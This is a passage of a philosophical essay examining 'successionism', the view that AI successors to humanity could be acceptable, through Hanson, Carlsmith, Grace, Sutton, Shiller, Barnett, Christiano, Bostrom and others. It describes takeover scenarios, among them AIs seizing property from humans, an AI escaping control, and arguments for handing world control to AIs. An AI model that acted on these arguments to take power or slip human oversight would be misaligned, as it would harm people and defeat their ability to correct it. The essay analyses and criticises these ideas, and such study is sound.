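Hanson calls the hostility to AIs "othering", which means marking out a group for suspicion or exclusion. Carlsmith (2024), in *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?*, answers that some differences deserve suspicion. If Bob differs from you because he likes to murder people, you may keep him away from your children. Liberal tolerance has never been unconditional, and even ordinary ethics needs an account of why you can own a laptop but not a slave. Carlsmith adds that Yudkowsky and those who share his fears are generally willing to care about conscious AIs, whatever material their minds run on. The charge of prejudice fits people who recoil from metal minds, but not people who have a forecast about what those minds will do, unless the forecast comes from prejudice.

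### What AIs would inherit

Hanson himself predicts that AIs will resemble us because we will make them that way. *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (Quillette, 2023) gives his reasons. He expects many organisations to supply AIs under pressure from law and competition. These organisations and their customers will roughly choose the values implicit in what the AIs do, test the AIs in unusual situations, and mostly suffer the consequences of mistakes themselves. He expects AIs to think and act roughly like humans because they must fill roles that humans have shaped.

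He expects traces of this to last. He told Mowshowitz that evolution often has several stable outcomes, so early accidents survive, as they do in where cities stand and which languages people speak. In his summary of the conversations, he predicts that our AI descendants will differ from the AIs of an alien civilisation as much as we now differ from those aliens' biological ancestors. But he does not expect AI values to stay close to ours forever. He thinks they will drift along with human values while AIs are a minority of the economy, and keep drifting with less human influence once AIs dominate it.

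The market might not preserve consciousness, which Grace most wanted to keep. Hanson suggested that customers would pay at least 5 per cent more for an artificial cook or chauffeur that had experiences than for one that had none. Grace suspected people might prefer the one without. If she is right, competition would tend to remove consciousness from AIs wherever that is possible. Even if Hanson is right, customers can only check whether an AI seems conscious. He thought the easiest way to make an AI seem conscious would be to make it conscious, but he gave no evidence for this.

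Carlsmith thinks Hanson is too quick to conclude that AIs will have values like ours because they will learn to fit into the human economy. Hanson's own view of companies supports this criticism. He told Aaronson that law and competition may be what makes large corporations serve us, whether or not they share our values. If so, an AI's good service in a human role is weak evidence that it shares our values.

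### A country to retire in

Hanson relies on law because he expects values to diverge eventually. In 2009 he asked his students what sort of robots they would want, and most wanted weak ones that were short, stupid and easily killed. Experts at a workshop he had recently attended would accept powerful robots, but mostly agreed that it was very important for the robots to have the right values. Hanson thought both groups wanted the wrong things, and answered them with the comparison to moving abroad that he later made to Aaronson.

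He added that when robots are vastly more capable than we are, we will be like people choosing a country to retire in. We will have few skills to sell, so we will mostly need our hosts to respect property. If the robots keep the peace with us under the same law they use among themselves, our "retirement income" should buy us a comfortable, though not central, place from which to watch.

Hanson developed the argument in *Seek Peace, Not Values*, a 2010 reply to the philosopher David Chalmers. Chalmers had written that a powerful AI with the wrong values would be a disaster relative to ours, and that even one merely neutral about some of our values would, in the long run, produce a world that did not conform to them. Hanson replied by listing three standard reasons to fear foreigners: our ancestors evolved a fear of strangers, richer people may outbid us, and war and theft still happen. He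 argued that only the fear of strangers has much to do with differing values, and that trade, contracts and treaties have made it largely obsolete. Similar values can even make things worse, since someone who wants a sea view is better off with rich neighbours who prefer mountains.

The same post gives a less comforting example. When cars arrived, people who loved working with horses could expect lower wages, but the horses did far worse, since most could no longer do enough work to cover the cost of keeping them. Hanson argues that humans are better protected because, unlike horses, they can own things, so modest savings and secure property rights could support many descendants.

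After readers misunderstood him, he added that values do matter and robots may well be dangerous, but that obsessing over how far their values differ from ours distracts us from better precautions. He recommended that humans and robots live intermingled, so that many alliances would include both, and that they use the same institutions to settle disputes within each group and between the two.

In the Quillette essay on reasonable fears, Hanson considers what would make robots obey. He admits that a coalition of AIs could seize everything, and that most humans might then be killed or starve, but he notes that working adults could do the same to retirees today. Economists, he says, do not think kindness is the main thing stopping them. Would-be robbers fear punishment and disapproval, and they know that a successful seizure would make the next one easier and that they could be its victims.

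The comparison makes his case look stronger than it is, because workers have parents among the retired and expect to retire themselves. If they voted for a law that let the young rob the old, they would eventually become its victims. AIs would not face that risk, because they will never grow old and become human.

Grace had already examined this question in a blog post, where she wrote that she used to think law would protect us only while AIs were about as weak as we are, but had partly changed her mind. In her account, law is a commitment by a very large group to side with whoever is being dominated in smaller conflicts. Two of the things that sustain this commitment don't depend on human nature. Plotters have trouble recruiting a majority before someone reports them, and people who join one successful robbery must expect to be targets of another. AIs might lack two other supports, compassion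 and conformity. To judge how much compassion matters, she suggested looking at people whom most of us would not mind robbing, such as criminals and hated minorities. She thought, though she had not studied this closely, that they usually fare worse than others but much better than they would without law.

She concluded that the weak can survive alongside very powerful agents, as long as there are many of them and none outweighs the rest. She worried more about a clear dividing line in society. If everyone can see where the law could stop applying, conspirators can coordinate without talking, and robbing the people beyond the line need not suggest that anyone else is next. Humans would be safer among a great variety of robots and human-robot mixtures. This supports Hanson's advice to live intermingled, but it also shows how much his argument depends on people following it.

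In another post she supported Hanson's preference for law with a reason he had not stressed. She wrote that an AI that wanted your happiness would in principle be far better than one that merely traded with you. But almost everyone would have to trust its maker about its values, whereas outsiders can check whether it follows a rule. We regulate companies by law for the same reason.

None of this helps if one AI becomes stronger than everyone else combined, as Grace acknowledged. Hanson told Hanania, in *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*, that an AI with a million equally capable rivals would have to avoid angering them. He put the chance of one AI rapidly taking over and ending the world below 1 per cent. Carlsmith thinks Hanson too readily assumes that legal and social incentives will keep protecting humans when AIs hold most of the hard power.

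David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and one of Hanson's partners in the 2023 conversations, has since made a related objection that doesn't assume a sudden takeover. He told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that Western states have treated people well for two or three centuries because the states needed them, and because freedom and private property were the best way to produce growth. If AIs do the work, that need disappears. Property owners could still have a legal claim on the AI economy, but the state that enforces the claim would lose little by cancelling it. Hanson's retirees would then depend on the state continuing to honor their claims out of habit.

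### Asking the Greeks

Suppose that law holds, and our descendants, human or artificial, peacefully make a world we would find worthless. Carlsmith takes this forecast of Hanson's as a premise and argues that a person who cares about the future should then want more control over it. Hanson describes the control that worried people demand as brainwashing. Carlsmith replies with an example in which a boulder is about to hit a button that will create a paperclipper called Sally. You push the boulder so that it hits another button and creates Bill, who believes in moral duties. You have not brainwashed Sally, because she never existed. Steering the future in this way also does not require making today's opinions permanent, since you can leave room for moral progress that you would endorse on reflection.

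We may still be glad that the ancient Greeks failed to make us more like them. Hanson made a similar argument to Mowshowitz, saying that we exist because our ancestors did not foresee how strange things would get and did not coordinate to stop it. But as with Goertzel's appeal to history, the people judging the change already have the values it produced. Carlsmith imagines a future full of creatures who want to maximise suffering. They too would be glad that we had not interfered, but that would give us no reason to approve.

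Carlsmith's test is whether the Greeks, after full reflection, would be glad that they had not controlled us. Hanson and Mowshowitz disagreed about this. Hanson said people of the past would be appalled that we have abandoned their gods, talk back to our elders, and care more about romance than about duty to family. Mowshowitz thought that many of the old attitudes were practical, and that a man who worshipped Apollo for the benefits would not mind stopping once he learned there were none. Hanson answered that most people do not think of marriage, war or death in such practical terms.

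Success in that argument would weaken Hanson's own position. If the Greeks would be horrified by our world even on reflection, and we should control the future as little as they did, then we should expect to be horrified on reflection by the future we get. Carlsmith asks why that would be good.

Hanson's best answer is that preventing drift could do more harm than allowing it. When Grace asked whether we should try to reduce the risk that our descendants forget what we care about, he said that this seemed neither feasible nor fair. He fears that a civilisation able to prevent unwanted change everywhere would never dare to send colonists to other stars, because it could not control them, and would slowly decay at home. He would prefer a vast future of very weird descendants to that. He has since become alarmed about human cultural drift, though his worry is that it may leave us less able to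 survive.

A commenter under *Robin Hanson and I talk about AI risk* suggested, as a compromise, delaying any large drift until we understood values well enough to judge where it was going. He did not think more than ten years, out of a billion, was too long to spend on this. Hanson had given Grace a reason to doubt such plans when he said that if the engineers of 1960 had spent twenty years thinking about computers before building any more, they would probably not have learned much.

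The argument that preventing drift would do more harm than allowing it is serious, but it treats drift as a loss we should bear. It also weakens the parity claim, because two changes can go equally far and differ greatly in how hard they are to prevent. Fixing the values of free people for generations would require a tyranny, while choosing a machine's goals before anyone switches it on might require much less. Hanson conceded in 2012 that makers of AIs might manage what parents cannot. He thinks nobody could guarantee those goals forever, and that a creature whose values could never change would be a poor thing. But giving AIs better initial goals may be worth the effort even without a guarantee.

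### Whether Hanson would accept any successor

According to Lantz, Mowshowitz raised the any-successor objection by asking Hanson how bad the AIs would have to be before he wished that we had never built them. Hanson first defined the threshold as the point where he would have preferred humanity to live for some further number of years and then go extinct. Pressed for an example, he said that he found such judgments very hard. He had already told Grace that the paperclipper was a cartoonish extreme that no evolutionary setting would favour. Finally he allowed that a vast, uniform future without any complexity would be pretty disappointing, because the universe already looks like that to him and he hopes for something better.

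He does not hold Boundless Acceptance, so the objection does not show that he contradicts himself. His limit on acceptance also respects parity, since a uniform galaxy would disappoint him whether humans or machines had made it.

It is harder to say whether the limit is principled. It does not follow from loyalty to one's lineage, since a lineage that fills the galaxy with identical descendants has triumphed. It also cannot come from the ladder of abstraction, because Hanson found no principled place to stop on it. He has stopped at complexity, which is a very high rung. He is entitled to do so, but then Grace is equally entitled to stop a little lower, at conscious enjoyment, and he cannot object that her choice lacks a principle.

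Complexity is also a poor limit on its own, because it would admit a complex civilisation devoted to torture. In a later interview, Info-Tech's *AI Is Probably the End of Humanity (and Why That's OK)*, Hanson says he puts little weight on the future sharing his cultural values. He mainly wants civilisation to get big, as long as its parts are about as content, or find their lives about as meaningful, as most humans ever did. This is a much better limit, because it rules out both the torturers and a busy galaxy in which nobody feels anything. But it still restricts what successors can be like, and it rests on a value that Hanson holds and some possible successors would lack.

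In practice Hanson relies on his forecast for assurance that the future will stay within that limit. He told Mowshowitz that someone reasoning from first principles might have expected the Earth to hold a single species, the one best at catching sunlight. He argued that the variety of life shows how much room competition leaves for specialists. Mowshowitz replied that variety collapses wherever humans optimise hard, as it does where we live. Hanson said this was because human needs are simple, and he expected a larger economy to support more kinds of activity.

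If he is right, competition will prevent the uniform future without anyone having to forbid it. A single victorious AI would end that competition, and Hanson favours some precautions against this. In his summary of the conversations, he endorses legal liability for an AI that suddenly escapes control in this way, and a requirement that developers train AIs inside secure operating systems.

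## Do those who welcome AI successors accept any values at all?

Even Hanson would not welcome every successor, since he would be disappointed if one kind of creature filled the galaxy with copies of itself. The any-successor objection assumes that almost everyone would reject some successors. It has no force against someone who would accept any successor, even paperclippers.

At least one such person replied to an essay by Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. The essay was about when an AI without our goals would still be worth handing the universe to. The reader answered that paperclippers were not really so bad, because human civilisation would have left a permanent mark on the universe even if it died out, and our descendants in a million years would not share our values anyway. The reader saw little reason to think that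 those descendants' values would seem less ridiculous than making paperclips. The reader strongly preferred that the AI not kill anyone, but cared only a little less about a flourishing paperclipper than about flourishing descendants.

Someone who takes this position accepts the conclusion of the any-successor argument. They accept human value drift, judge AI value change by the same standard, and so give up the claim that some AI values would make the future unacceptable.

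Another reader replied that a caveman would pity us for having no caves, hunts or campfires until he learned that we have better shelter and plenty of food. Our descendants might likewise pursue love, joy and beauty in ways we could not recognise. The first reader objected that we differ very little from cavemen, but a mind copied into a computer might differ from us more than we differ from dinosaurs.

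Christiano had met this indifference to paperclippers a few times among futurists, but thought it rare. He much more often found that people who were relaxed about AI agreed that a universe of identical paperclips would be bad, but thought it unlikely. This was only his impression, but the views of the better-known advocates of succession mostly support it.

### Intelligence and fitness

Richard Sutton, an AI researcher at the University of Alberta who won the Turing Award in 2025, sometimes sounds as if intelligence alone would make an AI an acceptable successor. According to Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, which reposts part of a Wall Street Journal essay, he once asked why AI should not be more powerful than people if it becomes smarter than they are. When the essayist asked whether he would be at peace with AIs that decided to wipe out humanity, Sutton replied that he did not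 think there was "anything sacred about human DNA". That answer is about what successors are made of, so it doesn't show whether he cares what values they have.

He explained himself at more length in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Sutton thinks that succession, either to AI or to humans augmented by it, is inevitable for four reasons:

- No government or organisation can impose a single view of how the world should go.
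- Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence functions.
- They will not stop at the human level.
- Over time, the most intelligent beings around will gain resources and power.

Patel accepted all four of Sutton's points. They support a forecast of succession, and Sutton himself said that some of the futures it covers are bad. Sutton has separate reasons for welcoming succession. He sees it as a success for humanity's long effort to understand itself, and ranks the arrival of designed minds with the formation of stars, planets and life.

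Sutton relies heavily on the comparison with children. He asked the Journal's writer whether a parent would want a button to turn off a child who did the wrong thing, and told Patel that children will always come up with values that seem strange to their parents and grandparents. Patel granted the comparison, but replied that Nazis were human too, and that we would worry about handing power to the next generation if we expected them to be Nazis. Sutton answered that most people have never had much influence over who controls states or atom bombs, and that he is open to change because he thinks the present is pretty bad. Patel said that a Russian who disliked the tsar should still have asked what kind of change a revolution would bring before joining it.

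Sutton then agreed that we should try to make the future good, and added that change should be voluntary. His condition would exclude an AI that exterminated us, but it does not limit what successors may value, since people might freely hand the world to successors with dreadful values. When Patel proposed giving AIs good values, as parents try to do with children, Sutton asked whether there were any values that everyone could agree on. Patel did not think so, but noted that parents teach honesty without waiting for everyone to agree on the true morality.

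In another remark, Sutton weakens his own comparison by contrasting children, whom we make without understanding how their minds work, with AIs, which we design and can therefore change. If he is right, parents have an excuse for their children's strange values that AI designers would lack.

Effective accelerationism comes closer to setting no condition. *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, by the researcher Jan Kulveit, quotes Guillaume Verdon, the physicist who founded the movement and writes as Beff Jezos. Verdon holds that the universe favours futures in which matter has adapted to capture more free energy and turn it into entropy, and he wants the movement to advance this process. A paperclipper that took stars apart to power its factories would advance it very well. Any AI able to displace humanity has already shown its fitness, so requiring fitness cannot separate good successors from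 bad ones. Bostrom has also rejected the inference that the fitter deserve to win.

Read literally, Verdon's principle permits successors with any values. But this follows from what he left out, and it is unclear whether his followers would still accept it if asked about an AI that only wanted to make paperclips. The same caution applies to an October 2026 post by Elon Musk, reproduced in Torres's *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (2026). Musk wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be a great success for a "biological bootloader" (a bootloader is the small program that starts a computer's main system). Many readers took him to mean that machines should replace us. He did not mention what the superintelligence should value, but one sentence is poor evidence that he would accept any values, especially since he objected when Larry Page wanted to let digital minds take over.

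### Descent from us

The roboticist Hans Moravec popularised the idea that AIs would be our "mind children". *The Memetics of AI Successionism* quotes him as saying that he is less alarmed than many because he considers future machines our progeny, "built in our image and likeness, ourselves in more potent form".

In calling AIs our progeny, Moravec conflates being made by us with being like us. If progeny only means something we made, the condition excludes no AI successor, because people would have made the paperclipper too. But a paperclipper is not in our image and likeness, or at least not in any respect that Moravec would want to celebrate. His calm about AI successors depends on resemblance, so there is a limit to which ones he would welcome, although "likeness" leaves that limit very vague.

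The philosopher John Danaher states a similar condition more carefully in *Why we should create artificial offspring*. He argues that creating artificial offspring could make our own lives more meaningful, partly because their lives would continue after we die and give us a "collective afterlife". Their lives have to be human-like to do this, since someone comforted by the thought of others carrying on our projects would take no comfort in a galaxy of paperclip factories.

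Other people would accept successors that have very little in common with us. At a 2025 symposium in New York on creating a "Worthy Successor" to humanity, Vox reporter Sigal Samuel sat beside a researcher from a major AI company who did not mind if humans failed to survive. He reasoned that the human spirit would in some sense live on because the AIs had been trained on human text. But a paperclipper could also have been trained on human text. It could know everything people have written about love and use that knowledge only to manipulate them.

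Sutton further weakens descent as a reason to welcome AI successors. He told Patel that we can choose to regard AIs as our offspring and be proud of them, or to say that they are not us and be horrified. If he is right, we would have to decide whether to welcome AIs before we could call them our offspring, so their being our offspring cannot be a reason to welcome them.

### Conscious successors

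Derek Shiller gives the most careful philosophical argument for replacement in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*. He assumes that we will be able to make artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every way that matters morally, including consciousness, and that we could fairly easily leave out human failings such as ageing, cruelty and arbitrary bias.

Shiller also adds the principle that when a modest sacrifice on our part would make later generations much better off, we should make it, even if this changes who will exist. He defends it by pointing out that most people think it wrong to ruin the climate for our own profit, even though the victims would owe their existence to the policies that harmed them. Since those policies would leave no particular person worse off than they would otherwise have been, the wrong must consist in choosing a future with less well-being. Shiller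 sees no good reason to condemn that choice without also favouring a future with more well-being.

Resources are finite, and the land and energy that support human lives could support better artificial ones. He concludes that once this becomes possible, we should engineer our extinction to make room for them.

Shiller rules out force and suicide. Humanity would dwindle over generations, living alongside its artificial descendants, and nobody would have to give up having children. He also grants that a token number of humans might remain for the sake of diversity.

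Shiller's conclusion is extreme, but he is very selective about successors, imagining creatures that are wise, loyal, respectful and deeply caring. He says that sceptics may read his paper as a *reductio* of its own assumptions, and suggests three they could reject: that we can create artificial minds and know that we have done so, that anything of value in us can be replaced, and that we owe much to future generations. He claims that it is morally irrelevant whether our progeny are silicon or flesh, but he uses this to argue that we should choose the better kind. He never appeals to the drift of human values to excuse a worse one.

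Barnett accepts a much wider range of goals. In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* (Barnett, 2024), he first considers the question as a total utilitarian, who wants the greatest sum of well-being or satisfied preferences, whoever has them. He imagines a civilisation of conscious paperclip makers who enjoy their work. He doesn't think a human's desire for a luxury watch is much worthier in itself than an AI's desire to make a paperclip, and satisfying either could be good for the one who has it. A utilitarian who counts preferences might value satisfying an AI's preferences whether or not the AI is conscious.

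Barnett openly compares AI successors to future human generations. When a commenter suggested making AIs share our preferences first and deciding about replacement later, he answered that we will be replaced either way. In his view, we can die of old age and leave the world to the next generation of humans, or develop AI and risk leaving it to AIs, with a chance of living much longer ourselves. He also cares about people alive now and supports useful work on alignment for their sake, though he generally opposes pausing AI development.

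His happy paperclip makers show that a strange goal need not make a future worthless, but not that a utilitarian can accept any goal. Christiano distinguishes between an AI whose welfare matters and an AI whose plans we should be glad to see carried out. A conscious AI might deserve kind treatment and still do terrible things with the galaxies. As one of Christiano's readers described, an AI indifferent to suffering might create enormous numbers of suffering worker minds if pain were an efficient way to direct them, and its goals would give it no reason to stop.

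Barnett could reply that humans have no better record. He points out that people breed conscious animals mostly to eat them, and that few humans are utilitarians. He also relies again on his forecast that AIs will share many of our moral concepts. These are reasons to doubt that AIs would do worse than we would, but they would not lead a utilitarian to accept AIs that did.

Daniel Faggella, the market researcher who organised the New York symposium, asks for more than enjoyment. Vox reports that he told the audience consciousness may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe, a flame for which humanity is only the present torch. If AI could carry it further, with kinds of bliss and moral value that we could never imagine, he asked, shouldn't we let it? David Shapiro, who used to believe that humanity was a stepping stone to machine life, describes Faggella's related idea of "potentia"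 in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor* (2026) as, "as far as I can tell", a spark of life. These terms are too loose to determine exactly which successors would qualify, but an AI that let consciousness die out would not be a worthy successor by Faggella's own account.

Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, argue that humans have absolute intrinsic value and that we should prevent their extinction. They also suggest preparing AI successors to preserve and hand down what is valuable in us, in case a catastrophe such as runaway climate change makes extinction unavoidable. They allow that these successors might lack subjective experience.

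In his commentary *AI Successors Worth Creating?* (2024), Erler grants that unconscious AI systems might in theory even be us. Some philosophers think a person survives as long as later mental states connect in the right way with earlier ones, and an unconscious system might have those connections if beliefs and memories are only matters of function. But Erler doubts that such survival would be worth much. He argues that few of us would want extra years as a sleepwalker, even if we wrote a great novel in that time, if no one, including us, would ever consciously read it. He asks readers to imagine a world of systems like AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, each advancing its own field beyond anything achieved before, with nobody there to notice.

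Lavazza and Vilaça also suggested that a superintelligence that ended humanity might, depending on its characteristics, be a tolerable successor. Erler thinks this is unlikely in the usual scenarios, where people build an unconscious tool that pursues its task in some perverse way, such as giving everyone cancer to speed up the search for a cure. Lavazza and Vilaça's reply, *That's Why is Worth Continuing to Think About Our Successors*, points to research that connects miniature models of the brain to digital devices and may help us understand machine consciousness. Such research could help us find out which systems have experiences, but it would not make a future without experiences more valuable.

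### Values reached by reflection

Some people who would hand over power to AIs care most about how those AIs arrive at their values. Christiano calls an AI a good successor if he would rather give it control of the world than accept a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of extinction and a 90 per cent chance of an AI aligned with us. He thought some unaligned AIs would qualify and guessed, with great uncertainty, that handing control to them could recover about a quarter of the value lost by failing at alignment.

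He rejects the comparison of AIs with children as a reason for confidence, because comparing them with the corporations we create would be just as accurate. Optimists imagine our automated children spreading through the universe and making some strange equivalent of art, but one could as easily imagine an automated PepsiCo pursuing some strange equivalent of profit. He thinks neither comparison is good enough to settle the matter.

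His own argument for some unaligned successors begins with the golden rule. If we would want an alien civilisation to give us a chance, perhaps we should do the same for it. As an example, he describes a scheme that he calls implausible and "completely insane". We would simulate a planet until evolution produced a civilisation slightly less mature than ours, then show its people the real world and give them control. If every civilisation did this, each would lose its own home and gain one elsewhere, and all would avoid a 10 per cent risk of extinction. Selfish civilisations could cheat by keeping their planets and accepting new ones. So we would test the simulated people first, and give control only to those who would do the same for others.

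The test allows great variety in art, food and family life, but a paperclipper would fail it unless it had some reason to cooperate. Even a civilisation that passed would be Christiano's second choice. He would much rather build an aligned AI, because that would give people longer to think before making an irreversible decision. Barnett objects that this assumes humans would use the extra time well, and sees no reason for a utilitarian to trust the human species in particular. They disagree about who is likely to choose well, but both think that some choices would be better than others.

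In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) is more eager to give up control but also sets more conditions. Bentham's Bulldog argues that AIs should make most high-stakes decisions, but only after we have strong evidence that they are not scheming, are good at philosophy, will change their minds for good reasons, and otherwise have stable preferences. They should also be intelligent enough for the decisions we give them and have already proved themselves on smaller ones, such as running a company. Bentham's Bulldog thinks giving a misaligned AI control of the world would be "extremely bad".

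Bentham's Bulldog uses value drift to answer the worry that reflective AIs might reach conclusions alien to us. If our values drift, the future will be alien to us whether or not AIs are in charge. Keeping our values roughly the same over very long periods would require a frightening kind of lock-in, as if the ancient Egyptians had forced their values on every later society. But drift, left alone, would favour whatever values spread best, which are unlikely to be either ours or the right ones. Bentham's Bulldog therefore concludes that we should prefer AIs that change their values by careful moral argument.

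So Bentham's Bulldog accepts a good deal of parity but not drift. They guess that a future in which nobody deliberately pursues good values would have less than a tenth of the value of one run on a sensible compromise between moral views, which in turn would have less than a tenth of the value of the best future. An ordinary human future would then achieve under 1 per cent of the value possible. People who raise the descendants objection expect this sort of conclusion to be embarrassing, but Bentham's Bulldog treats it as a reason to hand over to AI successors.

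The post argues that we already hand the future to later generations whose values differ from ours, because we support open-ended reflection that improves values over time. But it also holds that humans rarely reflect much about morality and that selection drives long-run change. If so, handing the future to the young is a poor precedent for handing it to careful philosophers. Testing AIs' philosophical ability is also difficult. Bentham's Bulldog suggests asking professional philosophers whether AIs have become better at philosophy than the best humans, but notes that philosophers have not agreed on the questions on which almost all future value depends.

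### Where the unconditional version comes from

The press has often described successionism as unconditional. In *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*, a Futurism summary of the Wall Street Journal essay, Landymore says that proponents want to create AI life at all cost, even if it eliminates us. Sutton does not fit that description in his interview with Patel, where he wanted change to be voluntary and the future to be good.

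The 2026 reporting describes a wider range of attitudes. At Faggella's symposium, Vox met people who wanted to upgrade humans and others who wanted descendants beyond humanity. A biologist there hoped to have AI design a merger with humans and then to "take it off the leash", and expected only a select group of people to make the transition. In *Handing over humanity* (2026), Ruxandra Teslo quotes someone at a big AI lab who expected a hopefully benevolent AI to rule us permanently. He did not prefer this outcome, but he saw no alternative once superintelligence arrived and thought it much better than everyone dying. His resignation to losing control does not mean he would be content with any ruler.

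Nobody has counted how many people hold these views. Vox, whose reporter met staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI at the symposium, says successionism is not a fringe view, while Shapiro calls its supporters a growing but still small chorus. Their number may matter less than their roles. Introducing a June 2026 interview for 80,000 Hours, Zershaaneh Qureshi reports that her guest, Jasmine Sun, worries that because so few people can build the most advanced AI, their personal beliefs may shape decisions for everyone.

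In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Kulveit argues that successionist ideas spread because they relieve discomfort, whether or not they are true. On this account, someone who builds AI and knows the arguments about its dangers has trouble seeing themselves as a good person, and may also grieve at the thought of human achievements becoming obsolete. Part of the relief is hearing that the future will be good.

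A commenter objected that it is bad form to psychologise opponents before answering their arguments, and that one could write much the same post about people who fear AI. Kulveit replied that he had somewhat overlapping concerns about the spread of ideas about AI doom. The objection is correct on the question of whether successionism is true, because a comforting belief may still be true. Kulveit had already acknowledged this and included a short list of counter-arguments in an appendix. One is that successionists slide from claiming that some form of succession might one day be desirable to the much bolder claim that whatever succession we are likely to get will be good.

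His theory still helps explain why unconditional acceptance is so rare. If people need to hear that the future will be good, hardly anyone would take comfort in an ideology that told them the future might be worthless and they should not mind. Successionists can comfort more people by setting a condition that sounds demanding but that they can expect any likely AI to meet. Requiring successors to be "conscious" or "our children" can work this way if nobody asks how we would check.

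### Whether the conditions apply to humans too

A few people would accept AI successors whatever their values. An anonymous reader of Christiano's essay states this position most plainly, and Verdon's principle implies it, though he hasn't said so. Most of the others would reject a paperclipper, or at least an unconscious one. The any-successor objection applies to them only if they also accept unlimited drift in human values and see no relevant difference between that and AI value change.

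Someone who requires only that successors be conscious can tolerate any drift in human values, because biological humans could come to value almost anything and still be conscious. Barnett comes close to this view, but a utilitarian also has to care about what people do to others. If our descendants came to enjoy cruelty and filled the galaxy with victims, the suffering would count against them just as it would against AIs.

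Setting conditions on successors' values is inconsistent with accepting unlimited drift. If AIs must be caring, or must reach their values by good reasoning, then by parity our descendants must too, and nothing guarantees that they will. Shiller and Bentham's Bulldog accept this, and both think that humans already fall short. Yet Shiller would let people go on having children, citing a right to reproductive autonomy, and Bentham's Bulldog suggests a compromise in which humans keep full control of the solar system while AIs decide what happens in the rest of the universe. Neither would create an AI with our faults and give it control of a solar system, so in practice both treat humans as having claims that do not depend on how good their values are.

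## The case that uncontrolled human value change is also a catastrophe

Some writers accept the conclusion of the descendants objection and deny that it is absurd. Four years before Hanson and Yudkowsky began their debate, Nick Bostrom (2004) argued in *The Future of Human Evolution* that our own descendants, left to themselves, might ruin the future. He sets aside sudden disasters, including runaway AI, and describes how competition among future people could gradually remove everything we care about while civilisation keeps growing richer and more complex.

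Bostrom argues against what he calls the Panglossian view. On this view, we can trust evolution to continue in good directions because it has led from microbes to conscious minds, and the last few centuries have brought longer and better lives. Bostrom replies that we would see a successful past however rare success was, because planets where life died out early have no observers. And even if our past progress was almost inevitable, whatever produced it may stop. He thinks the evidence gives no strong reason to expect either a good or a bad outcome, and asks what we should do if the bad one is the default.

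### Two ways to lose everything slowly

One scenario begins with ems, which Bostrom calls uploads. They copy themselves, and researchers learn to separate a mind's abilities into modules and connect them with modules from other minds. An upload with accounts to do can then buy time from a company he names Arithmetic-Modules Inc., without knowing any arithmetic itself. Later it can hire a language module to put its thoughts into words, and finally an executive module to inspect its goals and run its life. Uploads that prefer to do their own thinking may enjoy it, like people who knit their own cardigans, but they work less efficiently than the others and lose ground to them.

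These mindless outsourcers could build a society far cleverer than ours in which nobody has any experiences. Bostrom compares its members to corporations and states, which are highly complex but which most of us value only for what they do for people. He agrees with Hanson that it makes no moral difference whether a mind runs on neurons or silicon, but he objects that these machines would lack experiences. He also admits that the scenario might not happen, because whole minds of a roughly human kind may remain the most efficient if the parts of a mind have to fit one another closely. But that may be true only of brains made of neurons, which cannot copy their parts or send large amounts of data to other brains.

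In the second scenario, all work and no fun, everyone stays conscious but has nothing left to enjoy. We like jokes, love, sport and friendship because liking them helped our ancestors to reproduce. In future the fittest workers might be those who do nothing but drab, repetitive work to improve "the eighth decimal of some economic output measure". Ten years later, in *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, a passage from his book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) is more careful about how such workers would feel and warns against projecting our own feelings onto them. You would hate to work constantly and never see your family again, but a mind selected for that life might not. A world of contented workers would still lack most of what is on his list, though it would be much less terrible than a world of miserable ones.

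### Why present comfort is weak evidence

People today have leisure and rising incomes despite centuries of competition. Bostrom explains this apparent counterexample by arguing that we live in an evolutionary disequilibrium. A man who wanted as many offspring as possible would donate to sperm banks as often as he could, but hardly any man does. Our instincts evolved before modern contraception, so people in rich countries have far fewer children than they could support. The economy has therefore grown faster than the population, and average income has risen.

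If technology stood still, Bostrom would expect selection to close this gap by spreading either a direct desire for offspring or a dislike of birth control. He cites the Hutterites, an Anabaptist sect that rejects birth control and whose women have nine children on average. Uploads could close the gap almost at once, because they can copy themselves in moments and have no childhood. Their population might double within days, faster than any economy could grow.

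The disequilibrium makes leisure possible, but it doesn't explain why we enjoy it. Our Pleistocene ancestors also danced and joked. Bostrom thinks such behaviour may have evolved as costly display, which advertises hidden qualities as a peacock's tail does. He doubts that future minds will also need to show off. Much display in nature serves sexual selection, and uploads need not reproduce sexually. An auditor might also inspect a mind directly, just as lenders now prefer bank statements to Rolex watches. Some display is also worthless in itself. At the potlatch ceremonies of the Kwakiutl, in the American Northwest, for example, chiefs competed by destroying vast amounts of wealth.

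Kaj Sotala's blog post *Technology will destroy human nature* uses a laboratory experiment to illustrate what selection does when a constraint disappears. In 1967 the biologist Sol Spiegelman put a strand of viral RNA in a dish with all the materials it needed to copy itself, then repeatedly moved some of the copies to a fresh dish. After 74 generations the strand had shrunk from 4,500 bases to 220, because everything that did not help it copy itself had become a burden. Sotala thinks that our bodies and surroundings hold human nature in place in a similar way, and that technology will remove these constraints one by one. The comparison makes simplification look more certain than it is, because the RNA only had to copy itself, while future minds will also have to find resources and deal with clever rivals.

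### Losing ground without dying out

Bostrom uses "eudaemonic" for agents that keep their consciousness and their pastimes. They could lose to agents that don't keep them in two ways. They might run out of resources and become extinct, or they might live on indefinitely, perhaps in undiminished numbers, while their share of the world's population and wealth shrinks towards zero. Bostrom calls the second outcome a disaster too, because the other agents would use up space, sunlight and matter that could have supported better lives.

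Hanson's comfortable retirees would be an example of the second outcome. Whether this is a disaster depends on how much it matters that possible good lives never exist. Someone who cares mainly about actual people may see nothing wrong with a small share of an enormous economy. Bostrom would welcome unconscious robots if they increased the total resources of eudaemonic agents, however small those agents' share became.

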